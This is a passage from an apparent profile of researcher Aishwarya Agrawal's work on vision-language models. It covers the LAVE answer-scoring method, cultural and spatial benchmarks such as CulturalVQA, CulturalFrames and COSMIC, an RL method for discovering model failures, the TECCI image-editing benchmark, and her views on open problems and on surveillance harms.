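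LAVE gives a language model instructions and eight worked examples, followed by the question, the human reference answers and the answer to be marked. The language model writes a short reason and then a rating of 1 (incorrect), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (correct). LAVE converts the rating r to a score of (r − 1)/2, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1. It also discards reference answers that are much rarer than the most common one, since these are often mistakes.

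The language model never receives the image. The reference answers usually contain enough information, because the people who wrote them had seen the image. When the researchers checked 100 examples by hand, they needed the image to judge only 12.

To test LAVE, the researchers collected human judgments of models' answers to about 22,100 questions. In 16% of cases, people accepted an answer that VQA accuracy had scored below 0.5. The researchers sorted 400 of these cases by hand and found that the most common reasons were questions with several valid answers, answers with more or less detail than the references, and synonyms. For a photograph of a flag, VQA accuracy gave "american" zero because the references were "usa" and "united states of america", while LAVE gave it full marks.

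They compared the methods by rank correlation with the human judgments, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. LAVE scored 68.91 with GPT-3.5, compared with 60.13 for VQA accuracy. With Flan-T5, a free model, LAVE scored 64.99, only about a point above the best older method.

LAVE's advantage was largest for models that phrased their answers freely and for datasets with only one reference answer per question. VQA accuracy matched human judgments slightly better than the GPT-3.5 version of LAVE in three of the nine combinations of model and dataset, all involving BLIP, an older model that made more mistakes. LAVE also sometimes accepted wrong answers, such as "sink" for the question "What is this kind of sink called?"

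VQA accuracy was also better on yes/no questions, with a correlation of 91.37 against 88.40. More than a third of these questions had both "yes" and "no" among their reference answers, which made the language model's ratings less reliable. The model sometimes accepted replies such as "tile" to "Is the floor made of wood?", which people marked wrong. Adding a warning in capital letters to the instructions helped only slightly.

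LAVE is slower than string matching, its best version required paid access to GPT-3.5, and the language model's explanations sometimes contained made-up facts. Mañas and colleagues therefore recommended VQA accuracy for routine checks during model development and LAVE for the final comparison. On the one dataset where they compared the two, both methods ranked the models in the same order, but the top two models' scores were closer under LAVE.

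## Research in Montréal and public views

Agrawal's small group at Mila and Université de Montréal, the MAIR Lab, listed six doctoral students, two master's students and a visiting student in December 2025. Its papers usually list students first and Agrawal last, the customary place for the senior researcher. Much of the group's work still examines what vision-language models get wrong, as her thesis did, but it now covers cultural knowledge, spatial reasoning and image generation. Mila's list of her papers includes a hospital study of eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, that is almost certainly by a namesake.

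### Cultural knowledge

Anyone who can see the image can answer most questions in the original VQA dataset. Answering those in CulturalVQA, which the group released in 2024, also requires knowledge of a particular culture. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) recruited people familiar with the cultures of eleven countries to write questions about images from the web. The researchers asked for questions that would be easy for someone from the same culture and hard for an outsider. One question is what an Ethiopian woman is using to prepare coffee, and the answer is a jebena. The dataset has 2,378 questions about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions.

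The researchers also checked whether a language model could guess the answers without the image. GPT-4 did much worse that way, even when they told it the country or gave it the names of things Google Lens had recognized in the image.

They scored answers with LAVE, the group's own language-model marking method. These are the results for the best model overall and the best open one, in percent:

| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 |
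|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.44 | 52.53 |
| Canada | 72.00 | 67.50 |
| India | 69.68 | 53.85 |
| United States | 66.77 | 71.38 |
| China | 65.22 | 53.04 |
| Germany | 61.54 | 48.72 |
| Turkey | 59.92 | 41.35 |
| Iran | 57.39 | 30.43 |
| Ethiopia | 56.38 | 26.60 |
| Rwanda | 46.41 | 28.73 |
| Nigeria | 43.27 | 33.92 |

Awal and colleagues describe the models as strong on North America and weak on Africa. The weakness on Africa is clear in the results, but GPT-4o did best on Brazil and better on India than on the United States.

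Raw scores are also hard to compare between countries, because people disagree more in some than in others. When the researchers marked each person's answer against the other people's, the average was only 56% for Rwanda and 62% for Nigeria, possibly because each country contains several cultures. GPT-4o's low scores there are therefore partly due to human disagreement. GPT-4o scored less than 7 points below people from Canada and the United States, but more than 13 points below people from Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia, even though its raw score for India looks good.

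Some of GPT-4o's errors came from confusing things that look alike. For example, it called a naghali (a traditional Iranian storyteller) a dervish. It also lost credit for saying that Turks drink tea from a "tulip glass", when the reference answer was "slim-waisted glass". That deduction seems harsh, since English speakers often describe the Turkish glass as tulip-shaped.

The group's next cultural benchmark, *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models that generate images include what a prompt implies as well as what it states. For example, a prompt for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but people familiar with these weddings would expect both.

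The researchers used GPT-4o to turn descriptions of customs into 983 prompts, which people from the relevant countries checked. Four models produced 3,637 images, and three people from the relevant country rated each one. The countries were Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

Raters gave images less than full marks for matching the prompt in 44% of ratings. Within that 44%, the paper reports failure rates of 68% for stated expectations and 49% for implied ones, or about 30% and 22% of all ratings, with some overlap. Raters judged many of these images partly right, using the scale's middle option.

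In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments were about details stated in the prompt. In Japan and Iran, most were about implied details, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothing.

Nayak and colleagues also concluded that automatic scoring methods agree poorly with people. The best method had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of how well the images matched the prompts, but the correlation between human raters was only 0.38, so no method could have done much better. VIEScore, one of the best methods, provides stronger evidence against automatic scoring because the reasons it gave mostly differed from the raters' own. Judges using four language models rated the match between the two sets of reasons at 2.19 out of 5.

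Adding the implied details to the prompt may help. When the researchers did this for 200 of the lowest-scoring prompts, the average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. But they didn't have people rate the new images, so the result depends on a scoring method in which they had just found shortcomings.

Other groups have since found related weaknesses. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models did worse on questions about everyday culture when the wording changed. Pilot tests for *VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an art-criticism benchmark, found that cultural interpretation was harder for models than visual and technical analysis.

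### Two models in one room

*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, March 2026) introduces COSMIC, a benchmark that tests whether two copies of a model can combine different views of a scene by writing to each other. It uses two views of each of 899 computer-generated indoor scenes. One copy, the Answerer, gets the first view and a question, and the other, the Helper, gets the second view. They exchange messages for up to ten rounds, and then the Answerer chooses an answer.

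There are 1,250 questions, divided equally among five tasks:

- identifying an object that both can see
- counting objects in the whole room without counting any twice
- judging which object is nearest to or farthest from another
- working out the direction of an object that only the Helper can see
- deciding whether a map of the room is correct.

The researchers removed questions that a model could guess by giving a strong model only the Answerer's view and dropping any question it got right in all three attempts.

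Pairs of university students answered 250 of the questions and got 95% right. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking, got 72% on the same questions, compared with about 30% for guessing. On the full benchmark, it scored 92% at identifying shared objects but only 46% at judging direction. Even the strongest models scored close to the 50% chance level on the map questions, while the students scored 94%. Letting GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reason before each message improved their scores at identifying shared objects and judging distance, but not on directions or maps.

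Communication was only part of the difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68% when two copies had to talk and 78% when one copy received both views and answered alone. Even the higher score was well below that of the students, who did have to talk. The larger problem seems to be combining two views into one layout.

The researchers' own breakdown of errors points more towards communication. In 150 failed conversations by the best model, 46% of the errors involved matching objects between the two views, such as treating two different chairs as the same one. About 34% involved spatial relations, and 20% involved failing to recognize an object or its features. But the researchers picked 30 failures from each task, even though the model failed about half the time on directions and maps and only rarely on identifying shared objects. Spatial errors dominate the direction and map tasks, so they probably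 make up more than 34% of errors across the whole benchmark.

The students also talked more efficiently, using about 200 words per conversation while the models averaged 438. Once the students had agreed on a few shared objects, they mentioned fewer new ones, but the Gemini models kept listing more. When a conversation went wrong, the students recovered 79% of the time, compared with 28% for Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking, according to another Gemini model that judged the transcripts.

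Companies have released stronger models since March 2026, so the 72% may not be the current limit. A later paper on Mila's list, *How and What to Imagine?*, tests a possible remedy by having a model draw an intermediate picture of the scene before it answers. During training, the researchers hid parts of one view from the answering step so that the model had to use its drawing. Panoramic drawings worked best, and this training gave the best results on five benchmarks of real scenes.

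### Training a model to find another model's errors

People had to think of the weaknesses that CulturalVQA and COSMIC test. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, automated that step with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a numerical reward. A questioner model sees an image and writes questions about it. The model under test answers them, and a third model, the verifier, checks both the questions and the answers. Only the questioner learns. Its reward for each question is

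R = λ₁ · (d_meaning + d_wording) · V · (1 − C) − λ₂ · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid, meaning it is grammatical, has a clear answer and needs the image. C is 1 if the tested model answers correctly. A valid question therefore earns a reward only when the model answers incorrectly, and an invalid question earns a penalty. The two d terms are larger when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same image, and when few stored questions begin with the same words. The λ values set the strength of the reward and the penalty.

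The d terms were essential. Without them, the tested model got 67% of the valid questions wrong, but the questioner kept repeating a few templates that worked, such as "How many...?".

The failure rate was 47.6% with the full reward and small Qwen models as both questioner and tested model, compared with 32.2% for an untrained questioner and 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, judged the failures. It agreed with people on about 75% of a sample, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a human study supported the ranking.

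The paper reports "36 novel failure modes". To get this number, the researchers had language models label the skills each question required and group the labels. The questions from the reinforcement-learning method covered 131 skills, and 36 of these, including "threat assessment" and "path tracking", appeared in no other method's questions. The number is therefore closer to a count of new topics than of newly proven defects, and it depends on how the language models group the labels.

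The questions also became more complicated during training. One is about the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, and a person might get it wrong too. Still, the method can reveal weaknesses specific to one model. The smallest model failed on questions involving negation more than 55% of the time, but a larger one failed less than 8% of the time. Jain and colleagues tested only open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and left larger commercial models for future work.

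### Image editing

At Google, Agrawal has also moved into image generation. *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models edit photographs according to written instructions. The paper lists her under Google Research, with a note that she did part of the work at Google DeepMind.

One author took all 1,934 photographs over several years and kept them off the internet, so no model could have trained on them. They show text, clocks, vehicles, buildings, art, animals and nature. Gemini wrote 7,020 of the instructions, and the authors wrote another 530 intended to be especially hard. A typical task is to change the time on a clock or translate a sign.

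Five people rated each edit from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether it followed the instruction, whether it left everything else alone, and whether it looked good. An edit succeeded only if it averaged at least 4.5 on all three. These are the success rates on a sample of 1,315 tasks, in percent:

| Model | Followed instruction | Left the rest alone | Visual quality | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
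| Nano Banana Pro | 46.0 | 42.1 | 38.0 | 22.3 |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 46.9 | 39.2 | 36.6 | 20.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 34.4 | 19.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 41.4 | 38.4 | 28.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 42.0 | 9.6 | 21.0 | 5.7 |

The paper's abstract rounds the best result to 22%, which counts only nearly perfect edits. Many of the others may have been good enough to use. For example, an edit that gets 5 from four raters and 2 from the fifth fails because its average is 4.4.

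GPT Image 1.5 scored so low mainly because it changed parts of the photograph it should have left alone. People seem to have minded this less when they simply chose between two models' edits. In those comparisons, GPT Image 1.5 ranked slightly above Seedream 5.0 Lite, which had almost three times its success rate.

Changing a color was the easiest of the hand-written tasks, and Nano Banana 2 succeeded at it almost 80% of the time. Success rates for adding or removing objects or changing the artistic style were mostly below 20%.

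The researchers also built an automatic rater from Gemini, which they say matches human judgments with 74.7% accuracy. Human raters marked about 83% of the edits as failures, so if the accuracy figure refers to the overall pass-or-fail verdict, a program that failed every edit would have matched them more often.

### Her views on the field

Agrawal told AIhub in February 2026 that many of the easier problems of five or ten years ago are solved, and that models have "mastered" basic perception. But in a talk abstract published three months earlier by MS2Discovery (2025), a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, she wrote that models "still fail embarrassingly" at counting objects, understanding spatial relationships and representing different cultures.

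Counting and spatial relationships are fairly basic, so the two statements are hard to reconcile. In the interview she was comparing current models with those of 2015, and models have improved since then. But the results from COSMIC and CulturalFrames are more consistent with the talk than with the interview.

She named four open problems in the interview, including making models work across cultures and training them on less data. The best models learn from millions or billions of examples, which university groups can rarely afford. To reduce the data needed, her group developed PROGRESS, a method that tracks how quickly a model is improving at different skills and picks training examples from the skills where the model is improving fastest. It needs answers only for the examples it picks. According to the abstract on Mila's page, PROGRESS outperformed existing methods with much less data.

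Her third problem concerns visual representations, the internal descriptions of images that models learn. Image generators can produce detailed pictures of many things, yet their representations do poorly at simple classification. Agrawal wants to know why, because a representation that worked for both tasks would let a single model understand and generate images.

The last was robot control. A language model can list the steps for making an omelette, but a robot also needs information on how to hold an egg and how hard to squeeze it. Agrawal hopes that models have learned some of this from the internet and that researchers can extract it. She acknowledged that the models had not yet proved useful for such tasks.

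Her main advice to early-career researchers was that how they do research matters more than which topic they choose. She said that careful work that brings a new insight to an unfashionable problem can have more impact than poor work on a popular one. She also urged students to practise writing and speaking, which PhD programmes tend to neglect and which matter more as a career advances.

### Uses and harms

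In her 2018 Rising Stars abstract, Agrawal listed five uses for systems that combine vision and language. Such systems could describe surroundings to visually impaired people, teach children, work with personal assistants and make pictures on social media more accessible. They could also help analysts make decisions from surveillance data, and she gave the example of an analyst asking what kind of car a man in a red shirt had left in.

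Agrawal and six co-authors repeat the list of beneficial uses almost unchanged in the ethics statement of their 2022 cross-dataset study, including surveillance analysis and the example of the man and the car. They also add a list of harms. Someone could invade people's privacy by using visual question answering to search CCTV footage from public places. A system that reads bank cards or letters for visually impaired users could also keep or leak their personal information.

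The statement doesn't explain how to tell beneficial from harmful surveillance. The question about the man in the red shirt could be part of either, depending on who asks it and why.

Agrawal didn't discuss AI risk or regulation in the AIhub interview. Her biography for the 2025 talk lists "reliable, explainable and safe multimodal AI" as one of her research themes but doesn't state a position on AI safety.
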